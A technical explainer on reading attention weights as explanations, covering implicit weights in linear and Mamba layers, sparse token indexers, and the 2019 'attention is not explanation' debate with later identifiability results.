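Chen, Choudhari and colleagues (2026) derive linear attention by removing the softmax from ordinary attention. The weight on token *i* is then just the dot product of its key with the current query. Because the query is the same for every token, the head doesn't need to keep the keys and values apart. It can add their products to a matrix *S*, called the state, and apply the query to the total:

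$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t^\top q_t$$

Here *o*ₜ is the head's output. In Kimi K3's linear layers, the state of each head is a 128 × 128 matrix. That is 16,384 entries, as many as in the keys and values of 64 tokens if each vector had 128 entries. codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* points out that the head does the same amount of work at token ten as at token one million.

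A state that only accumulates soon becomes crowded, so newer designs also remove old content. Qwen's linear layers use a method called Gated DeltaNet. Moonshot introduced KDA in *Kimi Linear*, the 2025 report on a smaller model, and K3 uses a modified version. The basic update for both methods is

$$S_t = (I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)\, D_t\, S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top$$

The diagonal matrix *D*ₜ holds decay factors between 0 and 1, which fade the old state. Gated DeltaNet uses one factor for the whole head, while KDA uses a separate one for each dimension of the key. The term with the minus sign erases some of what the state holds under the new token's key. The last term writes the new value there with strength *β*ₜ.

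### The implicit weight of an earlier token

Although the head never computes a weight for an earlier token, the update implies one. Write *M*ⱼ for (*I* − *β*ⱼ*k*ⱼ*k*ⱼᵀ)*D*ⱼ, the matrix by which token *j* changes the old state. Substituting the update into itself, back to the empty state at the start, gives

$$S_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} M_t M_{t-1} \cdots M_{i+1}\, \beta_i k_i v_i^\top$$

Applying the query turns this into a weighted sum of value vectors, as in ordinary attention:

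$$o_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} w_{t,i}\, v_i, \qquad w_{t,i} = \beta_i\, q_t^\top M_t M_{t-1} \cdots M_{i+1}\, k_i$$

The number *w*ₜ,ᵢ is the implicit weight of token *i*. It depends on how well the token's key matches the query, and on how much its entry has been weakened or erased by later tokens.

Suppose two context tokens have keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), both written at full strength (*β* = 1), and the decay factor is 0.9 when the second arrives. The current token has the query (0, 1) and, for simplicity, leaves the state unchanged. Token 2's weight is the dot product of its key and the query, 0.8. Token 1's key has a dot product of 0 with the query, but its implicit weight is −0.432. This is because token 2's key overlapped with token 1's, so when token 2 arrived, the head subtracted part of *v*₁ from the state in the direction of token 2's key. The query points partly in that direction, so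 the head's output includes some of the subtraction.

The two weights add up to 0.368. A softmax head with the same keys and query would give the two tokens 0.36 and 0.64, which are positive and add up to 1. Without a softmax, weights can be negative and need not add up to 1.

Both differences affect an attribution score. A large negative weight changes the output as much as a positive one of the same size, but the two cancel in an average over heads. Taking absolute values before averaging prevents this. Since the weights have no fixed total, heads with large weights also dominate the average unless the analyst rescales the weights.

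Even a correct implicit weight does not measure the effect of removing a token. In the example, the output is 0.8*v*₂ − 0.432*v*₁. Without token 2 there is no erasure, and the output is zero. Removing token 2 therefore eliminates both terms, although the weights assign the second to token 1.

### Reconstructing the weights

The final state is not enough to recover the weights, because it has already merged the contributions of all the tokens. With the keys, write strengths and decay factors of every token, however, a program can compute them by working backwards from the query:

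1. Set a vector *u* equal to the query, and start at the current token.
2. The weight of token *i* is *β*ᵢ(*u* · *k*ᵢ).
3. Replace *u* with *D*ᵢ(*u* − *β*ᵢ(*u* · *k*ᵢ)*k*ᵢ), move to the token before and repeat step 2.

In the example, *u* is (0, 1) at token 2 and (−0.432, 0.324) at token 1, which gives the weights 0.8 and −0.432. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the context length, as it does for a row of ordinary attention weights.

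A logger can read a softmax layer's keys from the key-value cache, but for a linear layer, serving software keeps only the state, not the values needed to compute the attention weights. To save memory, vLLM (2026) does not store even this state at every small block of the prompt when serving Kimi K3. A logger must therefore save the needed values during the run or recompute them by replaying the text.

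The result is also slightly imprecise about position, because K3's linear layers pass their queries, keys and values through short convolutions that mix each position with the few before it. A weight on one position therefore partly reflects those earlier positions. This matters little when attributing a decision to a passage, but more when attributing it to a single word or digit.

### Hidden attention in Mamba models

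Researchers first extracted implicit weights of this kind from Mamba, an earlier recurrent design whose second version appears in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, unrolled its update in the same way. Mamba handles each entry of a token's vector, called a channel, separately. For one channel, the weight of token *i* at position *t* is

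$$\tilde{\alpha}_{t,i} = C_t \left( \prod_{j=i+1}^{t} \bar{A}_j \right) \bar{B}_i$$

where *B̄*ᵢ writes the token into the state, each *Ā*ⱼ fades the state at a later step, and *C*ₜ reads it out. The model computes all of these from the input. These weights don't come from a softmax either.

Ali and colleagues estimate that a Mamba layer produces about 100*N* times as many attention tables as a transformer layer, where *N* is the number of entries in each channel's state. A small image model built from Mamba layers has 384 channels per layer, while a comparable transformer has three attention heads. Each channel's table is a sum of *N* tables, one for each entry of its state.

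Two methods turn the tables into explanations. One averages the tables over channels and applies attention rollout. The other adds gradients, which measure how sensitive the predicted class is to small changes inside the model. It takes the gradients from the output of the whole Mamba block because the implicit weights leave out the block's gate, which scales the output of the recurrent part.

Ali and colleagues report that Mamba models get explainability scores comparable to those of transformers of similar size. Mamba's hidden attention is therefore about as good an explanation as a transformer's attention, which is a modest standard. Their study also concentrates on classification, where the decision is a single label, rather than on generated text. *Evaluating protein binding interfaces with PUMBA* (2025) later applied the approach to a model that assesses how proteins fit together.

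These results are weak evidence about how faithful the implicit weights of KDA or Gated DeltaNet are. Mamba's state only fades between tokens, but the newer layers also erase entries selectively. The two-token example shows how erasure can make a token's weight differ from the effect of removing that token. The implicit weights of KDA and Gated DeltaNet therefore need to be tested separately, by ablation on generated text.

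### When an indexer selects the tokens

Sparse attention keeps the softmax but applies it to fewer tokens. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a small extra network, the lightning indexer, that scores every earlier token before the main attention runs. For the current token *t* and an earlier token *s*, the score is

$$I_{t,s} = \sum_{j} w^I_{t,j}\, \mathrm{ReLU}\left(q^I_{t,j} \cdot k^I_s\right)$$

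The indexer has its own heads *j*, each with its own queries and keys. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The factor *w*, which depends on the current token, sets how much each indexer head counts. The layer keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores and computes ordinary attention only over those.

A token that the indexer doesn't select has a weight of exactly zero in every head of that layer. The indexer leaves out about 80% of the tokens at each step when the context has 10,000, and none when it has 2,048 or fewer. Selection also raises the weights of the remaining tokens, because each head's weights still sum to 1.

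A zero in the log can therefore have two causes. If a model overlooks an exception in a contract, the indexer may have dropped the clause, or it may have kept the clause, which then received weights so small that they rounded to zero. The indexer's scores distinguish the two cases, and a dropped clause's distance from the cut-off shows whether it narrowly missed selection. The scores take little space to save, because there is only one per token and layer. For 10,000 tokens at 2 bytes each, they take 20 KB per layer, as much as the weights of a single head.

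The indexer's scores also carry some information about the attention weights. In a warm-up phase, DeepSeek trained the indexer so that a softmax over its scores matched the layer's attention, averaged over heads. In the much longer second phase, training compared the two only on the selected tokens, so a dropped token's score is a less reliable guide to the weight it would have received.

Some models produce fewer scores to log. *IndexCache* (2026) proposes reusing one layer's selection in other layers, because scoring every earlier token in every layer takes a lot of compute in long contexts. Raschka lists two models that do this, GLM-5.2 and a preview of Tencent's Hy4. A log of such a model should record which layer each selection came from. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next selects small blocks instead of single tokens, so an unimportant token can be selected because of its neighbours.

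Selection also makes replays more sensitive to rounding. Rounding normally changes a weight only slightly, but near the cut-off it can change which token is selected, and the dropped token's weight goes from positive to zero. DeepSeek's indexer can run in 8-bit numbers, where rounding is coarse. A replay can use the same selection if the original run saved the selected positions.

### How a skipped token still affects the output

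The indexer makes a new selection for each new token and, in DeepSeek-V3.2, for each layer. It may skip a passage in one layer but select it in the next layer or for the next token. Even a passage that it selects for no decision token can influence the decision, because earlier tokens may have attended to it.

Suppose the first page of a case file says that the client is a minor, and page 40 mentions "the client" again. While the model reads the prompt, an early layer at the later mention gives the word "minor" a weight of 0.5, so the vector for "client" on page 40 contains some information from page 1. When the model writes its answer, a later layer selects page 40 but not page 1, and gives "client" a weight of 0.6, so the log shows zero for "minor". Multiplying the weights along the path, as attention rollout does, gives "minor" 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

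Indirect influence also occurs in full attention, but the source usually has at least a small direct weight. In a hybrid such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, information can also travel through the states of the 69 linear layers, which an ordinary log does not record.

Ablating context by deleting it captures its effect through all of these routes. Masking takes more care in a hybrid model, because an attention mask hides a token only from the softmax layers. The linear layers would still write the token into their states, so the experimenter also has to skip those updates and keep the token out of the convolutions.

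### Closed models

All of these methods require access to the model's internals. news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic offer their strongest models only through their own services. These services return text but no attention weights, so outsiders have to use a proxy model.

People without access to a model's weights may not know what an attention log would have covered. Alibaba released Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without its weights. According to TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released*, the company mentioned changes to the attention but had not published a technical report. In multi-turn conversations, the interface also returns the model's reasoning in an encrypted block. A proxy can't read that block, so it may lack some of the text that preceded the answer.

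A related open model would be the natural proxy. HeadTopics' *Alibaba veröffentlicht Open-Weight-Modell Qwen4-35B-A3B* describes the first open Qwen4 model as, in principle, a smaller Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. If Qwen4-35B-A3B keeps that model's layer pattern, three-quarters of its layers have no attention weights to log.

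## The 2019 tests of attention as an explanation

Using attention logs to explain a model's decisions assumes that a large weight marks an important input. The first serious tests of that assumption came in 2019 and used small text classifiers rather than models that generate text. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) concluded that standard attention weights do not explain a model's predictions. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) independently found that the weights predict importance only noisily. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) replied that Jain and Wallace's best-known experiment did not support their conclusion. Bibal, Cardon and colleagues wrote an introduction to the debate, *Is Attention Explanation?* (2022), and *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) still describes the question as debated.

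The typical classifier in these papers is a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions. At each word *t* it produces a vector *h*ₜ, the hidden state, which can contain information from the whole text. A single attention layer gives each state a weight *α*ₜ. With two classes, the predicted probability of one of them is

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\left(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\right)$$

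where *θ* is a learned vector and *σ* maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Such a model has one weight per word and makes one decision per text, so nobody has to choose how to average over layers, heads or generated tokens.

### Comparing attention with gradients and removed words

Jain and Wallace trained classifiers on seven binary classification tasks, including the sentiment of film reviews, the topic of newsgroup posts (baseball or hockey) and whether a hospital discharge summary carried the code for diabetes. They also trained models on question answering, using CNN news articles and short artificial stories, and on natural language inference, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The average text length ranged from 8 words for the simplest stories to 2,188 for the summaries of anemia patients.

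They compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. One was the gradient, which measures how sensitive the prediction is to a small change in the word while the attention weights stay fixed. The other was the change in the prediction when they left the word out, which is ablation one word at a time. To compare two rankings they used Kendall's *τ*:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

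If there are no ties, a *τ* of 0.4 means that the two rankings agree on the order of 70% of word pairs, where unrelated rankings would agree on about 50%. The average correlations for seven of the datasets were as follows, with a range where the classes differed:

| Dataset | Attention and gradient | Attention and word removal | Attention and gradient, without recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
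| Newsgroup posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Anemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| CNN questions | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Stories, two supporting facts | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| Inference (SNLI) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

The last column comes from a simpler model that processes each word separately before the attention layer. Its attention weights agree with the gradients much better. Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent network caused the weaker agreement, because it mixes the words together and a heat map then displays the weights as though each state still represented one word.

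Long texts contain many irrelevant words, and ranking them arbitrarily could lower *τ*. Jain and Wallace answered that this noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and word removal, but those two measures agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, by more than 0.2 on average, except on inference tasks. They conceded that attention might still match the other measures on the few most important words. This matters for attribution because users of a log mostly look at the top few sources.

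Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, reports a later objection that agreement between methods is a poor test because it assumes that one of them is nearly right. This objection weakens the comparison with gradients more than the comparison with word removal, which measures an actual effect on the prediction. But removing one word at a time undervalues repeated evidence, just as removing one passage at a time does.

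### Very different weights, nearly the same prediction

Jain and Wallace's second test became the better known. They kept the hidden states fixed, changed the attention weights and measured how much the prediction changed. In one version, they shuffled the weights among the words 100 times and took the median change in the prediction. Many predictions hardly changed, even when one word had originally held a very large weight.

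In the other version they searched for the most different weights that left the prediction almost intact. For each text, the search looked for new weights *α̃* that

$$\text{maximise } \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde{\alpha}, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat{y}(\tilde{\alpha}), \hat{y}(\alpha)\big) \le \varepsilon$$

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 for identical sets of weights and reaches its maximum, about 0.69, when no word has weight in both sets. TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities; with two classes, it equals the change in the probability of either one. The search allowed a TVD of at most *ε*, which was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. The full version looked for several sets of weights at once and also pushed them apart from each other. For many texts, the JSD between the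 original weights and those found was close to the maximum.

In Jain and Wallace's main example, the model gives a film review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and the attention weights highlight the word "waste". The search found other weights that highlight "was" instead, and the probability stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argued that the two words cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so a heat map that highlights either one is misleading.

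Such a swap is possible when the words have similar scores. In the formula for the prediction, the weights sum to 1, so the number that enters *σ* is a weighted average of one score per word, *θ* · *h*ₜ. Suppose three words have scores of −4.6, −4.5 and −4.7. Weights of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give an average of −4.600 and a probability of 0.0100. Reversing the weights to 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90 gives −4.685 and 0.0091. The divergence between the two sets of weights is 0.46, two-thirds of the maximum, but the prediction changes by less than 0.001. A recurrent network can produce such similar scores by spreading the evidence from one word over the states of the others.

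This also shows a gap in the argument about "waste" and "was". The state at "was" may contain information from "waste", so a model that attends to "was" can still depend on "waste". The swap shows that different heat maps can produce the same prediction. Only removing "waste" from the text would show whether it affected the prediction.

An example from the artificial stories is closer to the task of identifying an answer's source. The story reads "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden", and the question is where Sandra is. The model's original weights were highest on "garden" in the sentence about Sandra. The search shifted the weight to "garden" in the sentence about John, and the output changed by 0.003. Someone reading the second set of weights would attribute the correct answer to the wrong sentence.

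The diabetes task was an exception. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling the attention weights changed its output a great deal, and the search for alternative weights found only ones fairly similar to the originals. Jain and Wallace attributed this to a few words that almost determine the diagnosis on their own.

### Removing weights until the decision flips

Serrano and Smith applied a less demanding test. They asked whether the weights rank the hidden states correctly, and ignored how each state related to the original words. Their method sets one or more weights to zero, rescales the rest so that they sum to 1 again, and reruns only the final classification step. With the weights 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 from the earlier example, setting the largest to zero changes the other two to 0.731 and 0.269. Without the rescaling, the weighted sum would shrink to a size that never occurred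 in training.

The researchers trained models to classify questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics and to predict ratings from Amazon, Yelp and IMDb reviews on five- or ten-way scales. Some models attended directly to the words of a document. Others, called hierarchical attention networks, attended to words within sentences and then to sentences. For these, the researchers tested only the weights on sentences.

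Deleting the largest weight nearly always changed the output more than deleting a random one, and the exceptions were mostly near-ties. But the change was often tiny. In 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither deletion changed the decision of a recurrent hierarchical model. In only 8% to 12%, deleting the largest weight flipped the decision and deleting the random one did not. Redundant evidence explains part of this, since several sentences can each be enough to identify a question about sport. Still, these models typically attended to ten sentences or fewer, so Serrano and Smith found the result surprising.

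They then deleted weights one after another until the decision flipped. A good ranking should get there quickly. They compared four orders:

1. random;
2. from the largest attention weight to the smallest;
3. by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight;
4. by the product of the gradient and the weight.

Ranking by attention often did better than the random order, but it did much worse than ranking by the gradient. Sixteen of the models had a recurrent or convolutional encoder, a part that mixes neighbouring words before the attention layer. In ten of the sixteen, ranking by the gradient gave a smaller set than ranking by attention for more than half of the test documents. In every one of them, the documents on which the gradient gave the smaller set outnumbered those on which attention did by at least 1.6 to 1. One likely reason is that attention weights are never negative,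 so ranking by weight mixes states that support the decision with states that count against it, while the sign of the gradient separates them.

Attention did better, though, at identifying the single most influential state. In 14 of the 24 models, deleting the state with the largest weight flipped the decision more often than deleting the state with the largest gradient. Deleting the state with the largest product of weight and gradient flipped it more often than using attention weight alone in all 24. A log reader thus has somewhat better odds of finding the most influential source than of finding the full set of sources behind a decision.

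The number of deletions depended strongly on how far the encoder mixed the words. In recurrent models that attended to individual words, deleting a large share of the weights, sometimes nearly all of them, often left the decision unchanged. Far fewer deletions changed the decision in models with convolutional encoders, which mix only close neighbours. Models without an encoder needed fewer still, and in those models attention did about as well as the gradient or better. This fits the last column of Jain and Wallace's results, which came from other datasets and a different test. Together, these results support the most useful finding of 2019 for anyone who logs attention, which is that weights track importance well when each state still corresponds to one word, and less well as the states mix.

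### Four tests in reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the correlation results but criticized the search for alternative weights. In a trained classifier, the attention layer computes every weight from the hidden states, using the same learned parameters for every text. The search bypassed that layer and treated each text separately. For an average film review, it could set 179 weights freely, with only one probability to preserve. A real model would need a single set of parameters, trained together with the rest of the network, that produced suitable weights for all 25,000 training reviews. The search does not show that such parameters exist. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that their alternative weights might be unlikely under the attention layer.

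The reply also argued that if several sets of weights can support a prediction, the model's own weights may still be one valid explanation, though not the only one. Jain and Wallace had anticipated this argument and held that a model with several plausible explanations should highlight all of them.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests to replace the search and ran them on six of the two-way tasks. They first retrained the models with attention weights fixed to be equal for all words. This lowered F1, an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect, by less than 0.01 on the two news datasets. They dropped those datasets because attention weights can hardly explain much about a model that doesn't need attention.

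Next they trained the same model eight times from different random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary from run to run. The weights were surprisingly stable for sentences from film reviews (the SST dataset) but varied widely for patients without diabetes. It is therefore less remarkable that the search had found very different weights for such patients.

Another test moved the weights into a simpler model, which processes each word without seeing its neighbours. Wiegreffe and Pinter froze the LSTM's attention weights and trained the simple model to classify with them. They compared the results with equal weights, with weights that the simple model learned itself, and with weights from an adversary, a model trained to attend differently. The table gives the F1 scores:

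| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple model, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple model, own weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple model, LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple model, adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

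On all four datasets, the simple model performed better with the LSTM's attention weights than with its own, so the LSTM's weights are not arbitrary. The simple model performed poorly with the adversary's weights, except on the anemia dataset.

Training that adversary was the fourth test, and it repaired the flaw in the original search. A new model *a* learned to match the predictions of the original model *b* while moving its attention away, with the loss

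$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the new weights are from the old ones, and *λ* sets how much that distance counts. The adversary is an ordinary trained model, so its own attention layer produces the new weights.

On IMDb, one such model reached an average divergence of 0.615, close to the ceiling, while its predictions moved by 0.022 on average and its F1 score stayed at 0.905. The diabetes model's attention was harder to change without hurting performance. Its F1 score held at 0.775 with a divergence of 0.409 but fell to 0.690 at 0.646. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the original search had made attention look considerably easier to manipulate than it is, but that their own results should still make anyone cautious who wants one true, faithful account of a model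 from its attention weights.

Neither side's evidence settles whether attention weights are faithful in the sense that ablation measures. The adversary is a different model that can reach the same predictions in a different way, so its weights do not prove that the original's were wrong. The frozen weights helped the simple model, which shows that the LSTM attended to words that help predict the label. But a careful human reader's highlights might help the simple model too, without reflecting anything the LSTM did. The more direct evidence about a model's own weights comes from deleting words, as Jain and Wallace did, or states, as Serrano and Smith did. Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply does not refute either set of results.

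### Why not use a saliency method?

Bastings and Filippova thought the debate had skipped a step. Its participants wanted to know which input words mattered most to a prediction, and methods built for that purpose already existed. These are called saliency methods. Some remove inputs, and some pass relevance scores backwards through the network layer by layer. Others use gradients, and one of the simplest multiplies the gradient by the input:

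$$s_i = \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \cdot x_i$$

Here *x*ᵢ is the vector for input word *i* and *f* is the model's output for the predicted class. The gradient alone measures how sensitive the output is to the word, and multiplying it by the word's vector estimates how much the word contributed. A variant called integrated gradients averages the gradient over several steps between a blank input and the real one, because when the model is confident, its gradients can be close to zero even for important words.

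Unlike attention weights, these scores usually take in the whole path from the input to the output. Bastings and Filippova found it ironic that researchers judged attention by comparing it with gradients when they could have used the gradients themselves. Computing a gradient takes more work than reading attention weights, but only one backward pass after the usual forward pass, and a line of code. They accepted that attention may suit other purposes, and cited a study in which attention trained on human guidance helped people finish a task faster. They also noted that researchers have trained models to display misleading attention weights.

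The case for using gradients is strong for a developer studying a small classifier but weaker for a company serving a large model. Gradients require a separate backward pass for each decision to be explained, and each pass needs intermediate results from every layer, which serving software normally discards.

Saliency methods also have a mixed record. Chaszczewicz describes tests on image classifiers in which most of the methods produced much the same saliency map whether the network was trained on correct or random labels. Only two methods passed fully, although later work showed that the results of such tests depend partly on the task. The shortcomings of attention are therefore not evidence that gradients are faithful, and both need to be checked by ablation.

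### From one attention layer to a thousand heads

*Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) questioned whether these results would generalise. In its tests, replacing the attention weights with equal ones barely harmed text classification but substantially harmed inference and translation. A generating transformer needs attention even more, because it has no recurrent network to carry information between positions. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection that some classifiers have no use for attention therefore does not apply to it. But the weights of a model that needs attention can still be inaccurate explanations of its decisions. In Jain and Wallace's results, the question-answering models, which had to find an answer in a text, showed some of the lowest correlations between attention weights and the effect of removing words.

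The argument from alternative weights transfers poorly to large language models. A film-review classifier had on average 179 attention weights and two possible outputs. With a context of 10,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B has over ten million attention weights for each token it generates, and it chooses among more than 100,000 possible tokens. With so many weights, there are almost certainly very different sets that produce nearly the same output. In a long context, even a single head can produce an identical output from different weights. The existence of these alternatives would be little evidence about whether the weights the model used were informative.

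The effect of mixing is more likely to carry over to transformers, because every layer after the first also attends to mixed vectors. The mixing may be milder than in an LSTM, since each layer adds to a token's vector instead of replacing it, so some of the token's own content remains. The amount that remains may differ between layers, and a test that combines all the heads cannot detect this. Particular heads could still be reliable even if average attention gave poor results.

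Serrano and Smith warned that their flip test would not suit language models, because almost any change can alter which of many thousands of tokens is most probable. The top-*k* drop avoids this problem by measuring how much the probability of the original text falls. Serrano and Smith also left open whether models with many heads would behave like theirs.

Experiments on models that generate text have begun to fill that gap. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, raised attention to function words and found no consistent benefit. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used a method closer to Serrano and Smith's deletions. They took written reasoning from four models and set the attention weights on one step at a time to zero in a single transformer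 block. A short network then carried the altered result to the output, bypassing the remaining blocks. They scored each earlier step by the effect that zeroing attention to it had on a later step's probability.

Each ranking's score measures how far the log-probability of the later step fell when the text of the top-ranked steps, up to 20% of them, was removed. On maths word problems with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the attention-based ranking scored 107, where higher is better. A ranking based on removing each step's text scored 231. Asking the model to rank the steps gave scores between 89 and 107, depending on whether the prompt included an example.

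The comparison favours text removal, because the test itself removes text, and the short network leaves out computation that the real model performs. Setting an attention weight to zero also has a different effect here than it did in 2019. In a classifier with one attention layer, it cuts the corresponding state's only route to the output, but in a model with 32 layers, a step given zero weight in one block can still influence the answer through the other 31.

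## Why a large weight can carry little information

The 2019 classifiers had a single attention layer. The next round of studies mostly used BERT, a Google transformer that reads text in both directions and has 12 layers of 12 heads in its standard version. These studies examined the computation inside each head. A head multiplies each attention weight by a vector, so even a large weight adds almost nothing to the output if its vector is close to zero.

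### The length of what a token passes on

A head's contribution to position *t* is a weighted sum with one term for each token *i* that it can see:

$$y_t = \sum_i a_{t,i}\, f(x_i), \qquad f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)\,W_O$$

Here *x*ᵢ is the vector that enters the layer at position *i*. The matrix *W*_V and the constant *b*_V turn it into a value vector, and *W*_O converts that vector back to the model's full width to give *f*(*x*). *Attention is Not Only a Weight* proposed measuring the length of each whole term, *a* · ‖*f*(*x*)‖, instead of the attention weight *a* alone.

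The three tokens in the earlier example had weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If their transformed vectors have lengths of 0.1, 1 and 3, the terms have lengths of about 0.07, 0.25 and 0.27, so the token with the smallest weight contributes the most.

Real differences in length are usually smaller. In 992 Wikipedia excerpts, the standard deviation of the lengths within a head of BERT averaged 22% of their mean, which is enough to reorder tokens with similar weights but not tokens whose weights differ greatly. The exceptions are tokens whose vectors tend to be shorter when their weights are larger. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for the separator token that follows each paragraph in BERT's input, −0.25 for commas and periods, and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. Separators and punctuation therefore contributed little despite their large weights. This fits the idea that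 when no token is relevant to a head, the head puts its weight on a token whose vector is close to zero.

Common words also had shorter vectors. A word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector but only 0.06 with its weight. A log of weights alone therefore tends to overstate the contribution of words such as "the".

The same correction improved word matching in a German–English translation model. With the best layer and the weights read one step late, it cut the alignment error from 29.8 to 25.0. The established alignment program fast_align scored 28.4. An attribution needs the row that chose the word, where the error fell from 47.7 to 41.4 but was still high. Large contributions also did not reliably identify the best layer. The layer with the largest average contribution was the best one in the late reading, but choosing the layer this way for the row that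 chose the word gave an error of 83.0.

The correction takes little storage. The length of *f*(*x*ᵢ) does not depend on the token being generated, so a logger can store it once per head for each context token. For Llama-3.1-8B and 10,000 context tokens, this takes 20 MB, as much as the attention weights for a single generated token.

But a vector's length doesn't account for its direction. If the vectors of tokens 2 and 3 pointed in opposite directions, their contributions would nearly cancel, leaving a length of 0.025. A long vector may also change something that doesn't affect the next word.

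Part of a weight may have little to do with content. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) split the attention scores in GPT-2's first layer into six terms. Two of these depend only on the tokens' positions, and they favour nearby tokens. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's vector, while Llama rotates its queries and keys instead, so the split does not apply directly to current models.

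### Different weights, identical output

Jain and Wallace had to search for alternative attention weights that left a prediction almost unchanged. Brunner, Liu and colleagues proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) that once the context is long enough, different attention weights can give a transformer head exactly the same output.

Stack the transformed vectors of *n* tokens into a matrix *T*, one row per token, and write the weights as a row *a*. The head's output is *aT*. Any change *ã* for which *ãT* = 0 leaves the output as it was. The vectors in *T* span at most *d*_v dimensions, the width of the head's value vectors, so there are at least *n* − *d*_v independent changes of this kind. The weights must still add up to 1, which removes one more:

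$$\text{free directions} \;\ge\; n - d_v - 1$$

With 10,000 tokens and a width of 128, there are at least 9,871.

The smallest possible case has three tokens and vectors of width 1, for example 0.1, 1 and 3. The original weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.09 give an output of 0.5815. The weights 0.485, 0.506 and 0.009 also add up to 1 and give the same output. With the second set, token 2 ranks first instead of token 1, and token 3 loses nine-tenths of its weight.

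*On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) objects that the equation can have many solutions without there being many valid sets of weights, because softmax weights can't be negative. Brunner and colleagues had already covered this. Every softmax weight is greater than zero, so a small enough step in any free direction keeps them all positive. The step has to be tiny if it lowers a weight that is already close to zero, and in the extreme case, where one token has all the weight, there may be no other valid set of weights.

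Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues raised a better objection in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021). A head computes its weights from queries and keys, so it cannot produce every table of positive numbers. If the keys have width 64, every row of the score table is a combination of at most 64 rows. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a one-layer classifier on film reviews and built 1,000 alternative tables for each review of 66 to 128 tokens. All the tables exceeded the limit, so the head could not have produced any of them. They concluded that attention weights are more identifiable than Brunner and colleagues had suggested, though still not always unique.

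The restriction is tighter for a single generated token. The keys of the context are already fixed, so the head can vary only its query. In Llama-3.1-8B, the query has 128 numbers, and so does the output that the head would have to reproduce. The head therefore generally cannot shift its weights gradually while keeping the same output.

These alternatives show that some differences between weights have no effect, though they do not make a log of the actual weights wrong. If two passages contain the same sentence and their value vectors are almost equal, the head can divide its weight between them in any proportion and pass on nearly the same information. A log may then rank one copy far above the other, even though swapping their weights would barely change the head's output.

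Brunner and colleagues suggest removing the part of the weights that cannot affect the output. They drop the requirement that the weights sum to 1, project the weights onto the free directions, and subtract the result. They call the remainder effective attention. In the example it is 0.006, 0.058 and 0.174, which ranks token 3 first, as the contributions do. In BERT, effective and raw attention are identical for texts of up to 64 tokens and diverge as the text gets longer. Effective attention does not have raw attention's peak on separator tokens in the middle layers, which agrees with the vector lengths.

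In long contexts, effective attention cannot show which of several similar tokens the head attended to, because all sets of weights with the same output have the same effective attention. Effective attention weights can also be negative, which makes them harder to interpret as shares.

### Positions that no longer stand for their tokens

Correcting the weights within a layer doesn't show what the positions in that layer represent. Brunner and colleagues measured how sensitive the vector at each position in BERT was to each input token, as a share of its total sensitivity. The median share for the token at the same position was 30.6% after layer 1, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12. In the last two layers, a different token had the largest share at 30% of positions.

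A learned linear map, followed by a search for the most similar input token in the sentence, still identified 93% of the original tokens from their last-layer vectors. A vector can therefore retain a token's identity even when most of what influenced it came from other tokens.
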